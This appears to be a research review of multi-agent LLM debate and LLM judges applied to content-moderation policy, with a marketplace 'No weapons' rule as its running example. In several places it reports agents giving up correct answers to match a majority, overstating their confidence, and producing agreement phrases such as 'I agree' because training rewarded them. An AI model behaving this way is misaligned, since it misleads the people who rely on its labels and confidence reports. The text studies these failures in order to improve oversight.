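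Agents may also change their answers just because a prompt asks them to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies disagreed on about 1,000 questions, and each copy answered those again in three separate runs: alone, after reading the others' answers, and after reading the others' answers and reasons.

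When the copies reconsidered their answers alone, they changed 37% of them. A vote on the new answers was right on 77.35% of all the questions, up from 76.22%. A vote after the full exchange of reasons was also right on 77.35%, but the exchange used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected 107 of the group's wrong answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with self-correction in teams of ten copies of a small model. Each copy answered, then revised its answer twice. In debate, it read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasons, while in self-correction it saw only its own last answer. Another control filled the prompt with copies' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the extra text alone had an effect. All the teams voted at the end.

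| Task and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard maths: Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exam: Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every comparison, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used between 2 and 3.5 times as many tokens. Qwen benefited more from reasoning about other problems than from reasoning about the problem it had to answer.

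Bertalanič and Fortuna divide the damage into three kinds: agents conform to the most common answer, long prompts destabilise them, and the vote discards correct answers that some agents still hold.

| Task and model | Agents giving their peers' most common answer | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Problems where a correct answer lost the vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard maths: Qwen | 73.4% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
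| Ministral | 26.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama | 58.4% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Hard exam: Qwen | 85.5% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| Ministral | 80.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama | 70.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3% |

The conformity column overstates how often agents conform, because it counts every agent that holds the most common answer, including those that held it all along. On the exam, Qwen's copies already agreed 87% of the time before debating. The maths problems give better evidence of conformity. On these, agreement among Qwen's copies rose from 58% to 84% with debate but only to 73% with self-correction.

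Ministral's drop in accuracy on maths is the clearest case of a long prompt doing harm. Its copies gave up 70% of their correct answers, but they also agreed with one another less than under self-correction, so they weren't all switching to the majority answer. Adding unrelated reasoning to the prompt lowered accuracy by 17 points by itself, and relevant reasoning lowered it by another 11. Debate got 100 problems wrong that self-correction got right. In 56 of those, most of the ten copies had been right before the debate started.

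The column about lost votes is little evidence against debate. On the exam questions, self-correcting teams also outvoted correct answers, and with all three models they did so more often than debating teams. When ten agents choose among four options, at least one will often be right, perhaps by luck. If a policy has only two labels, any panel that disagrees includes at least one agent with the correct label.

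Bertalanič and Fortuna also blame the vote for a result they found odd. On the exam, debating teams did worse than self-correcting ones, even though Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers and lost only 12.9% of its right ones. The starting accuracy mostly explains this. About 60% of the copies' answers were right initially, so the individual agents weren't improving either, losing 7.7 points and gaining 7.6 from corrections.

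Debate still did worse than self-correction with a bigger model, Qwen2.5 32B, scoring 58.6% on the maths problems against 63.0%. Debate did better with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 90% on the exam questions after debate, 87% after self-correction and 86% with a vote on its first answers. Its copies seldom changed their answers, and when they did, they went from wrong to right several times as often as from right to wrong. An operator should hope for this pattern, but the test had only 100 questions, and debate didn't help the same model with maths.

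### What lets a correct minority win

The most favourable results come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. If an agent labels Rachel a knight and Violet a knave, any other agent can show that this is impossible, because Violet's statement would then be true and knaves always lie.

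Teams solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debating and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%. Some of this improvement probably comes from repeated attempts, because the agents rewrote their whole solution after discussing each character. The experiment had no self-correction control to measure how much. Still, the improvement is far larger than any in the experiments with exam questions.

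Wu and colleagues then used regression to see which features of a debate predicted its final accuracy:

- Reasoning strength mattered most. Teams whose first answers were better finished better.
- Mixing different models gave a modest benefit when the team included strong ones, and couldn't rescue a team of weak ones.
- Order made no detectable difference. This was the order in which agents discussed the characters, since the experiment didn't vary which agent spoke first.
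- Teams of four did better than teams of three, but the extra agent was always the strongest model, so this may be reasoning strength again.
- Teams that began without a clear majority did better, perhaps because their agents had no crowd to follow.

Majority pressure clearly affected individual agents. Those that started in a correct majority finished with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash left it in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. These changes were rare but contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind.

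Wu and colleagues also found that agents which followed sound arguments ended up right over 90% of the time, while most of the others were right less than 55% of the time. However, the model that rated the arguments had the solution in its prompt, so its ratings of soundness partly reflected whether an argument supported the right answer.

The number of correct agents matters as well as the agents' strength. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the answers of four peers and varied how many were correct. GPT-4o answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the ordinary debates, though, about half of the agents that kept a wrong answer after reconsidering it had no correct peer.

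Correct answers did have a small advantage beyond peer support. Hao and colleagues compared initially correct and initially wrong agents whose answers had equal support from their peers. After reading only their peers' answers, 33% of the wrong agents switched to a correct answer that a peer had given, while 24% of the correct agents switched to a wrong one. The martingale model rules out such an advantage.

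Adding the reasons raised those figures to 40% and 32%. The arguments made agents more willing to change their answers, but didn't widen the gap between good changes and bad ones. This is a poor result for debate, which is meant to let the better argument win. In a separate test on cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when no explanation was given, and 87% when the answer came with a plausible but wrong explanation.

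Prompting agents to resist their peers doesn't solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues tried this on the agents most likely to switch, harmful and useful changes both became rarer, and accuracy didn't detectably improve. Training agents to learn which peers to heed may work better. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which tested this approach on popular misconceptions, correct agents in the minority gave in to a wrong majority 18% of the time, compared with 42% in ordinary debate. Wrong agents in the minority adopted the correct answer slightly more often, and accuracy rose from 69% to 81%. It is unclear how to train agents this way for a policy whose disputed cases have no settled labels.

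### From checkable answers to policy labels

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied a panel that resembles one for content moderation. Seven judges from different companies read programs they could not run and labelled each one "correct" or "incorrect". They then read one another's verdicts and reasons and judged again.

In that one round, about 240 verdicts changed, but the panel got only two more programs right out of 291. The share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Nearly all the changes (96.3% in a slightly larger sample) were towards the majority. One judge had found a real bug and then dropped its objection, writing that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Asking the judges to look again on their own raised unanimity by about four fifths as much, so pressure from the other judges doesn't explain all of the rise.

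The panel was wrong about 24 programs before the debate, and in 16 of those cases at least one judge had dissented. After three rounds it was wrong about 22, and all 22 decisions were unanimous. A marketplace that sends split decisions to a person would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

The results may have been even worse for the contested programs. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs, including most of those with the closest votes, mostly because one judge's replies became unreadable. The 291 that remained were the easier ones.

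Agents can follow a majority without proof, so they are likely to do so in debates about policies too. Correcting a majority is harder because it usually takes something the other agents can check. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, six of ten teams improved on school maths and none did on common sense. A dispute over whether "No weapons" covers a bayonet letter opener is more like the common-sense questions, so agents should correct fewer wrong answers than they did on the logic puzzles and give up about as many correct ones. Agents that start with a strong opinion may hardly change their answers, as happens in some debates on matters of opinion.

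Some policy disputes depend on a point that agents can check, such as whether the policy permits shell-casing lamps or whether an agent overlooked a blade. A correct minority is most likely to persuade the others in these disputes, provided that the other agents are capable enough to check the point and the prompt tells them to.

When a case is ambiguous, an agent that is scored as giving up a correct answer may not have made a mistake. One of Wynn and colleagues' common-sense questions is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include both "wearing out" and "falling apart". Most people would accept either, but an agent that switches from one to the other may be counted as having lost a correct answer. Similarly, if reviewers split six to four in favour of allowing the letter opener, an agent that switches to "violates" is marked wrong even though four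 careful reviewers agree with it.

The marketplace can count corrections and losses in the same way on a labelled sample of its own listings, separately for clear and ambiguous ones. It would need to store each agent's first label, its label after a second look alone and its label after the debate. The policy's owner should also read the debates in which the only agent with the reference label gave it up. If that agent quoted a relevant line of the policy and the others ignored it, the debate is suppressing good arguments. If the agent had no line to quote, the policy may not cover that case.

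## Confidence and change of position during a debate

When the marketplace labels a new listing, it has no reference label to check against. It can see how much the agents agree and how confident they say they are, and both tend to rise during a debate. An operator could easily take this rise as a sign that the label has become more reliable.

Suppose a panel labels 100 listings and gives a confidence with each label, then debates them all and labels them again.

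| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct labels | 80 | 80 |
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 95% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 2 points | 15 points |
| Mistakes to expect at that confidence | 18 | 5 |
| Actual mistakes | 20 | 20 |

Accuracy has stood still, but anyone who goes by the stated confidence would now expect five mistakes instead of 18.

A gap like this does little harm if wrong labels still get lower confidence than right ones. The marketplace can then use a labelled sample to convert the inflated figures into realistic ones, and keep sending the least certain listings to a person. But if every label ends up at 95% confidence, the marketplace can't tell which 20 are wrong by converting the figures.

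Real debates seem to move towards that second situation. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates among open-weight models on medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, and the agents gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Average confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93.1, in debates that ended with the correct answer, and by 10.5 points, to 89.3, in those that ended with a wrong one. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank from almost nine points to less than four. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because agents that start lower have more room to rise. The study also had no run in which agents reconsidered alone, so the arguments may not have caused the increase.

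*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found even less information in agents' confidence on a task closer to policy work, judging whether a source supports a text. Confidence in the second round correlated at only 0.10 with correctness, but at 0.69 with the same agents' confidence in the first round. Labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, so a marketplace that sent only its low-confidence labels to a person would have been checking the more accurate ones. Debate did make confidence slightly more informative. The chance that a correct label had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.535 to 0.606, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna found the opposite with their small models, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers less well after a debate.

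### Two debaters who both expect to win

Confidence in a label is hard to check when nobody knows the correct label. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, avoided this problem by asking debaters for their chance of winning. They staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote at the same time in each round, so a model could read all the speeches from earlier rounds but not its opponent's current one. After each speech, the model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory.

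Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. The table gives the average bet after each speech.

| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies, with a prompt that calls the opponent equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, with a prompt that puts the chance at exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

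Only one side can win each debate, so the bets of well-calibrated debaters would average 50%, however good their speeches were. By the closing speeches, the bets of different models averaged 33 points higher. This excess can be measured without deciding who won, which is useful because the AI judges in the experiment often disagreed on the verdict.

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this a mathematical impossibility, which is a slight overstatement. Each side had just read its own closing speech but not its opponent's, and two calibrated forecasters with different information can both be at 75% some of the time, but in no more than a third of debates. If both sides bet 75% in 33 of 99 debates, and only one side does so in the other 66 and always wins, then 99 of the 132 bets win, which is exactly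 75%. If both sides bet 75% in more than 33 of the debates, fewer than 75% of the bets could win.

The models date from early 2025, and the rise depended partly on the prompt. When models were prompted to consider why their opponent might win, their average confidence rose by only 3 points instead of 10 or 11. Even so, a marketplace that assigns one debater to argue "violates" and another to argue "allowed" should keep their confidence out of the judge's prompt, because both will probably report high confidence whichever label is correct.

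### Agreeing with a message and changing a label

Agents that are free to choose their own label can agree with what another agent wrote without changing their own answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured agreement and changes of answer separately. It used 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can show whether the debates changed anything, but not whether the changes were improvements.

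Committees of two or three agents first chose an option independently, then replied to one another. In each turn, an agent wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering on a four-point scale, and stated its current choice. The program also set a tone for each turn. Agents were instructed to seek common ground in friendly turns, and to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason in hostile turns. Neutral turns had no extra instruction.

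The table shows the percentage of replies that reported strong agreement under each tone. The last column shows the percentage of cases in which an agent's final choice matched its first. It covers all tones together because tones changed from turn to turn within a debate.

| Committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Choice unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two agents, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 94.6 |
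| Two agents, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 92.2 |
| Two agents, different makers | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 94.5 |
| Three agents, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 | 95.8 |
| Three agents, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 | 96.3 |
| Three agents, different makers | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 | 96.6 |

One sentence in the prompt cut strong agreement from between 71% and 96% of replies to less than 20%, but agents still kept their first choice more than 90% of the time. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the agents' ratings mostly agreed with those ratings, so the replies themselves had become more critical, not just the ratings.

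This makes expressed agreement weak evidence about a label. Suppose one agent labels the letter opener "violates" and another replies, "I strongly agree that the blade's military origin matters." The second agent may still label the listing "allowed", because it agrees with the point but not the conclusion. If the marketplace's program stops the debate when it finds agreement in the replies, a friendly prompt will produce a consensus sooner, regardless of the policy. The robot experiment by Davila and colleagues used roughly this stopping rule. It is safer to have every agent restate its label in each round, and to compare the labels.

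Agreement was a better sign of a changed choice when it followed a challenge. In two-agent debates, agents that strongly agreed with a message opposing their choice changed it every time in committees from one model or one model family, and 55% of the time in mixed committees. These figures rest on only 16 to 20 turns each, but they suggest that an agent that really concedes usually changes its label.

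In mixed pairs, Qian also privately instructed one agent to oppose the other's central conclusion. The share of recipients that replied with some disagreement rose from about 26% to 76%, but only 7.7% changed their choice, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The opposition made one model, Qwen3.8-27B, less satisfied with its reasons, though it kept its answer. Its rating of its own earlier statement fell from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

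The high share of unchanged choices includes pairs that started with the same choice and so had nothing to settle. In many of the earlier experiments, agents changed their answers far more often, especially on exam questions where they initially disagreed. A changed answer doesn't prove that an argument persuaded the agent. When Hao and colleagues showed copies of GPT-4o their peers' answers without reasons, the copies changed 2,436 answers. In 55% of those cases, the same copy also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Only 39% were cases where the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it.

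Qian's experiment also suggests why confidence rises. Before the debate, Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once the prompt contained its stated answer, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to the agent merely having stated an answer, and later messages barely changed the probability. If a marketplace uses a model's probabilities after a debate, they may therefore mostly reflect whether the prompt includes the model's earlier answer.

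### Giving confident answers more weight

Confidence could still be useful if agents learned to report it honestly. In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, every answer counts equally and an agent's expected belief in the correct label never changes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* instead weights each answer in proportion to its stated confidence.

The same five agents as before each start with 3 for "allowed" (the correct label) and 2 for "violates", which gives a belief of 0.6 in "allowed". For every answer, each agent now adds the answer's confidence to the number for that label, instead of adding one. The result depends on which answers come with more confidence.

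| Confidence in correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Expected belief after one round |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

In the top row, belief drifts towards the correct label. The paper proves that this drift continues from round to round if the agents are identical, all read one another, and are more confident on average when they are right. Mathematicians call such a process a submartingale. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, expected belief stays at 0.6. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, expected belief in the correct label falls each round.

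The condition in the theorem isn't quite strong enough, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Suppose wrong answers always have a confidence of 0.5, while correct answers have full confidence 51% of the time and almost none otherwise. Correct answers then have slightly higher confidence on average, but expected belief falls a little. In practice, this flaw matters less than whether confidence correlates with correctness at all.

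The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matched correctness. Before training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on difficult questions was 22 points for Qwen and 26 for Llama. Training reduced these gaps to 15 and 17 points, so the models were still badly calibrated. However, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, which matters more for the drift, rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama.

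A second change made the agents' first answers more varied. The program drew ten answers and picked five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. It doesn't affect how agents update their beliefs.

Averaging the reported accuracies over the six benchmarks, which cover maths, common sense and exam questions, gives these percentages.

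| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with a varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Debate with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start and confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

With both changes, debate beats the majority vote by about two points, which is an improvement on ordinary debate. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from confidence. The fairest comparison is with agents that had a varied start and similar training but no reward for confidence, and the lead over them is two points for Qwen and one for Llama. The majority vote also came from the untrained models.

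A confidence-weighted vote on the trained agents' first answers would show whether the debate is necessary. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a vote in a system called ReConcile, which rescales each model's confidence and picks the answer with the largest total.

The varied start helped surprisingly little by itself, even though many more debates began with a correct answer. It put debate only about a point ahead of the vote, so most of those extra correct answers must have lost. With two labels, choosing for variety means including a dissenter whenever one appears among the ten answers. If each agent has a 10% chance of giving the correct label for the letter opener, the chance that at least one agent gives it is 41% with five agents and 65% with ten. Including that answer gives the agents a disagreement to discuss, but a lone dissenter still has to persuade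 the others.

In the one debate printed in the paper, five agents had to name the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon. Only one initially gave the correct answer, third quarter, with a confidence of 2 out of 10. The other four gave wrong answers with confidences of 2 or 3, so weighting by confidence would have cut the correct answer's share from 20% to 15%. But one of those four found the argument for third quarter stronger, changed its answer, and raised its confidence from 3 to 8.

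As a side effect of the training, agents also learned to skip the discussion and output only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". Such phrases in a transcript may therefore reflect the reward rather than the agent's assessment of the argument.

For ambiguous cases, the biggest problem is that confidence may be unrelated to correctness, or even negatively correlated with it. Agents that think of a bayonet only as a weapon may label the letter opener "violates" with high confidence, while agents that consider the permitted shell-casing lamps might reach the correct label, "allowed", with less confidence because they have weighed two readings. Confidence-weighted debate would then move the panel towards the wrong label faster than ordinary debate would. Training could correct this only if the disputed cases had settled labels.

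### One confidence figure for the whole panel

Even if the agents' confidence is informative, the marketplace needs a single confidence score for the label it records. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) proposed a method for getting one from two agents that each answer before and after reading the other's reasoning. The method first adjusts each agent's confidence using a labelled sample. An agent's second answer then replaces its first only if its confidence rose by more than a set threshold. This leaves one answer and one confidence score from each agent.

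If the two answers agree, the obvious way to combine confidences c₁ and c₂ is to treat them as independent evidence:

combined confidence = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Suppose both agents label the letter opener "allowed" with 80% confidence. Each agent's odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. If one agent is 80% confident in "allowed" and the other is 60% confident in "violates", the method keeps "allowed" and divides 4 to 1 by 1.5 to 1, which gives about 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence.

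But two agents that have read each other's arguments aren't independent, so combining their odds to get 94% counts some evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm of the combined odds by a discount, which they fit on labelled data. In 118 of 120 settings, the best discount was below 1. The median was 0.65. With that discount, two agents at 80% give a combined confidence of 86%, and the divided pair gives 65%. The discount barely changes the order of the labels by confidence, so it corrects only the level of confidence the system reports.

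They tested this on 30 pairs of open-weight models. In two of the five datasets, VAST and EZStance, the labels record whether the writer of a text supports a topic, opposes it or is neutral. These labels can be ambiguous in much the same way as policy labels. For instance, "Cyclists deserve better roads than this" could support a road-building plan or attack it. The table also includes hate speech and college exam questions. The first three columns of figures show the change in F1, in points, compared with the better of the two models working alone. The last two show the average gap between the combined confidence and accuracy, before and after the discount.

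| Task | Ordinary debate | Debate only after disagreement | Combined confidence | Gap, no discount | Gap, discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stance (VAST) | −6.0 | −2.2 | +0.4 | 12.7 | 6.0 |
| Stance (EZStance) | −8.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Hate speech | −3.3 | +4.8 | +1.6 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Exam questions | +4.4 | +3.1 | +1.9 | 15.4 | 9.2 |

Ordinary debate improved the exam answers but made the stance labels much worse, which suggests it may also work poorly for policy judgements. Combining the models' confidence mostly kept the stance labels from getting worse, but they were still not much better than one good model's.

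The combined figure was overconfident without the discount and reasonably well calibrated with it. The discount reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the five datasets from 10.0 to 5.5 points when confidence came from the probabilities of the model's words, and from 11.2 to 6.3 when the models stated it. One agent's adjusted confidence after an ordinary debate usually had a smaller gap than the combined figure, but was usually worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. Each pattern had one exception, both with stated confidence. The combined figure had a slightly smaller gap on hate speech, and the single agent's confidence was better at separating right exam answers from wrong ones. A marketplace deciding which listings to send to a person would usually be better off with the combined figure, because it usually separates right labels from wrong ones better.

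Elahi and colleagues' figures suggest, however, that nearly all the benefit comes from using two models rather than from the debate between them. They compared the full method with combining the two models' first answers, given before either had read the other's reasoning. When confidence came from word probabilities, the full method had no statistically significant advantage in separating right from wrong labels. When the models stated their confidence, the advantage was significant, but the median gain was less than half a point. The paper nevertheless calls combining the first answers "substantially less effective".

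All of this depends on the labelled sample. The stance datasets supplied about 2,000 labels or more for fitting. Each text had a single reference label, so "calibrated" means that confidence matched the chance of agreeing with that label. A good average can also hide poor calibration on the hardest cases. If a panel is right on 95% of 800 clear listings and 55% of 200 ambiguous ones, its overall accuracy is 87%. A system that attached 87% confidence to every label would look perfectly calibrated but be overconfident by 32 points on the ambiguous listings. The marketplace should measure the gap between confidence and accuracy separately on listings its own reviewers disagree on.

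## Rules that reasonable judges read differently

Two judges can know every fact about a listing and still disagree on its label because they read the rule differently. Better calibration doesn't remove that disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how common it is among models and tried two remedies borrowed from law.

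He and colleagues took their rules from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for training its model. Anthropic had worded the principles as advice for choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers rewrote 56 of them as rules for a single answer, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 then judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with the rules.

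### Disagreement among five models

The study measures disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judges give the same label. With two labels, if a share p of the judges gives one of them, entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose three of five models label the letter opener "allowed" and two label it "violates". Then p is 0.6, and entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split. A four-to-one split gives 0.722, so a single dissenter produces about three quarters of the highest value five judges can reach.

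On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most divisive rule required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. Those figures imply a three-to-two split in about half of the conversations.

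The change to "must" may have created much of the disagreement, which probably has little to do with different views of equality. If a user asks for a pasta recipe, the answer won't recognise anybody's right to equality. A literal judge will say that the recipe breaks the rule, while a judge that considers the rule irrelevant to cooking will say that it complies. Anthropic's original wording mostly avoids this problem, because a judge comparing two recipes can call them equally good on that point.

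Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, cite another study, by Clifford and colleagues, in which different judges applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

Dong and colleagues also have a way to detect rules that don't clearly apply. They ask each judge whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. A clear "permits" scores 1, a clear "prohibits" scores 0, and answering no to both scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average score, disagreement on the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which also runs from 0 to 1.

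Suppose ten reviewers judge the letter opener. If five are sure that the policy permits it and five are sure that it doesn't, x̄ is 0.5 and disagreement is 1. Both values are the same if all ten are undecided and answer no to both questions. But the formula can be divided into doubt within each reviewer and differences between reviewers. In the five-to-five split, all of the disagreement comes from differences between reviewers, and the marketplace has to choose between two readings. When all ten are undecided, it comes entirely from doubt within each reviewer, and the marketplace has to write a provision that the policy lacks.

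Asking a model how ambiguous a policy is doesn't replace this test. When Dong and colleagues wrote policies with deliberately misleading wording, a model's direct ratings failed to identify the divisive ones, but applying the policies to cases did identify them. A rule like "no weapons" can seem clear until someone has to decide whether it covers a listing for a letter opener.

### Telling judges how to read

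As a first remedy, He and colleagues tried adding a method of interpretation to the judges' prompt. They adapted twelve methods from a handbook of legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. A judge using the "narrow" method applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, while a judge using the "broad" method serves the purpose of the rule. Under another method, the judge treats any list in a rule as complete, so anything the list omits falls outside the rule.

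They tested the methods on the five rules that had divided the models most, with 5,000 conversations. The table gives average entropy.

| Rule, shortened | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of twelve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (lists are complete) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (every word adds meaning) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (lists are complete) |
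| Avoid assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, or make the parts compatible) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (make the parts compatible) |

The best method for each rule reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, but a lot of disagreement remained. With five judges, an average entropy of 0.40 means that at least one judge dissented in between 41% and 55% of the conversations.

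Entropy can rise when judges have fewer readings to choose from, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. Suppose nine of ten reasonable readings allow the letter opener, which gives an entropy of 0.47. If the marketplace then permits only two readings, one that allows it and one that doesn't, entropy rises to 1. In the experiment, one method slightly increased disagreement about human control, from 0.64 to 0.67.

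A bigger problem is that the best method changes from rule to rule. An owner who chose methods by entropy would treat one rule as a closed list and read the next by its purpose, only because the judges agreed more that way. The judges would be more consistent, but the policy would be harder to explain to the people who have to follow it.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy was to reword the rule. Qwen2.5 32B judged each conversation once with each of twelve methods, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to make the twelve labels agree more. These are the best of the rewrites that most human annotators accepted as keeping the original meaning.

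| Original duty, shortened | Rewritten duty, shortened | Entropy |
|---|---|---:|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Not promote or condone torture | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 → 0.033 |
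| Minimise long-term risks | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than those from prescribing a method, but the two tests aren't comparable. Rewriting only had to reconcile twelve readings by one model, and He and colleagues tested it on a different set of five rules. A rule that divides one model's readings may hardly divide different models, and vice versa. The five models already agreed about the torture rule in 76% of conversations. The equality rule divided them in 94% but was one of the five on which a single model's readings differed least, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting would help with the rule that most needed it.

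Three of the rewrites replace a positive duty with a prohibition. A pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't promote it either, so it can now pass under every reading. This is a sensible repair if the owner only wanted a prohibition, but it weakens the rule. An answer that describes torture without comment might break the original rule but satisfy the rewrite. He and colleagues themselves treat the difference between the two wordings as a change of meaning, although they mix up which one came first.

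A less constrained version of the rewriter turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can probably agree on whether an answer contains a song, so low entropy can mean either that the rule is clearer or that it has been replaced by a different rule that is easy to apply. He and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the result.

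### Who chooses the reading

If the marketplace tells its judges to read "No weapons" by its ordinary meaning, they might all label the letter opener "violates" because dictionaries define a bayonet as a weapon. If it tells them to read the rule by its purpose, they need to know that purpose, which the policy doesn't state. A marketplace that wants to prevent injuries might allow a dull desk ornament, while one that wants no war souvenirs would remove it. Either instruction could make the judges unanimous, but on opposite labels.

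Models could debate which instruction is better, and they might help the person who has to decide by working out what each would mean for the kitchen knives and antique swords on the site. But if the rest of the policy and the past rulings favour neither purpose, the models cannot establish by debate which one the marketplace has. The rewriting method of He and colleagues makes judgements more consistent but, as they acknowledge, does not guarantee that those judgements match the rulemaker's intent. The tutoring codebook had the same limitation, and improved only after experts supplied labels and reasons.

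If the marketplace doesn't choose a reading, the model will still apply one. Without instructions, the five models mostly read rules broadly, but on a few rules most of them leaned towards a narrow reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) warns that leaving interpretation to models moves authority over meaning from people who must justify their interpretations publicly to those who design and deploy the models. Since the marketplace itself deploys the model here, it would mainly be giving that authority to the model's developer.

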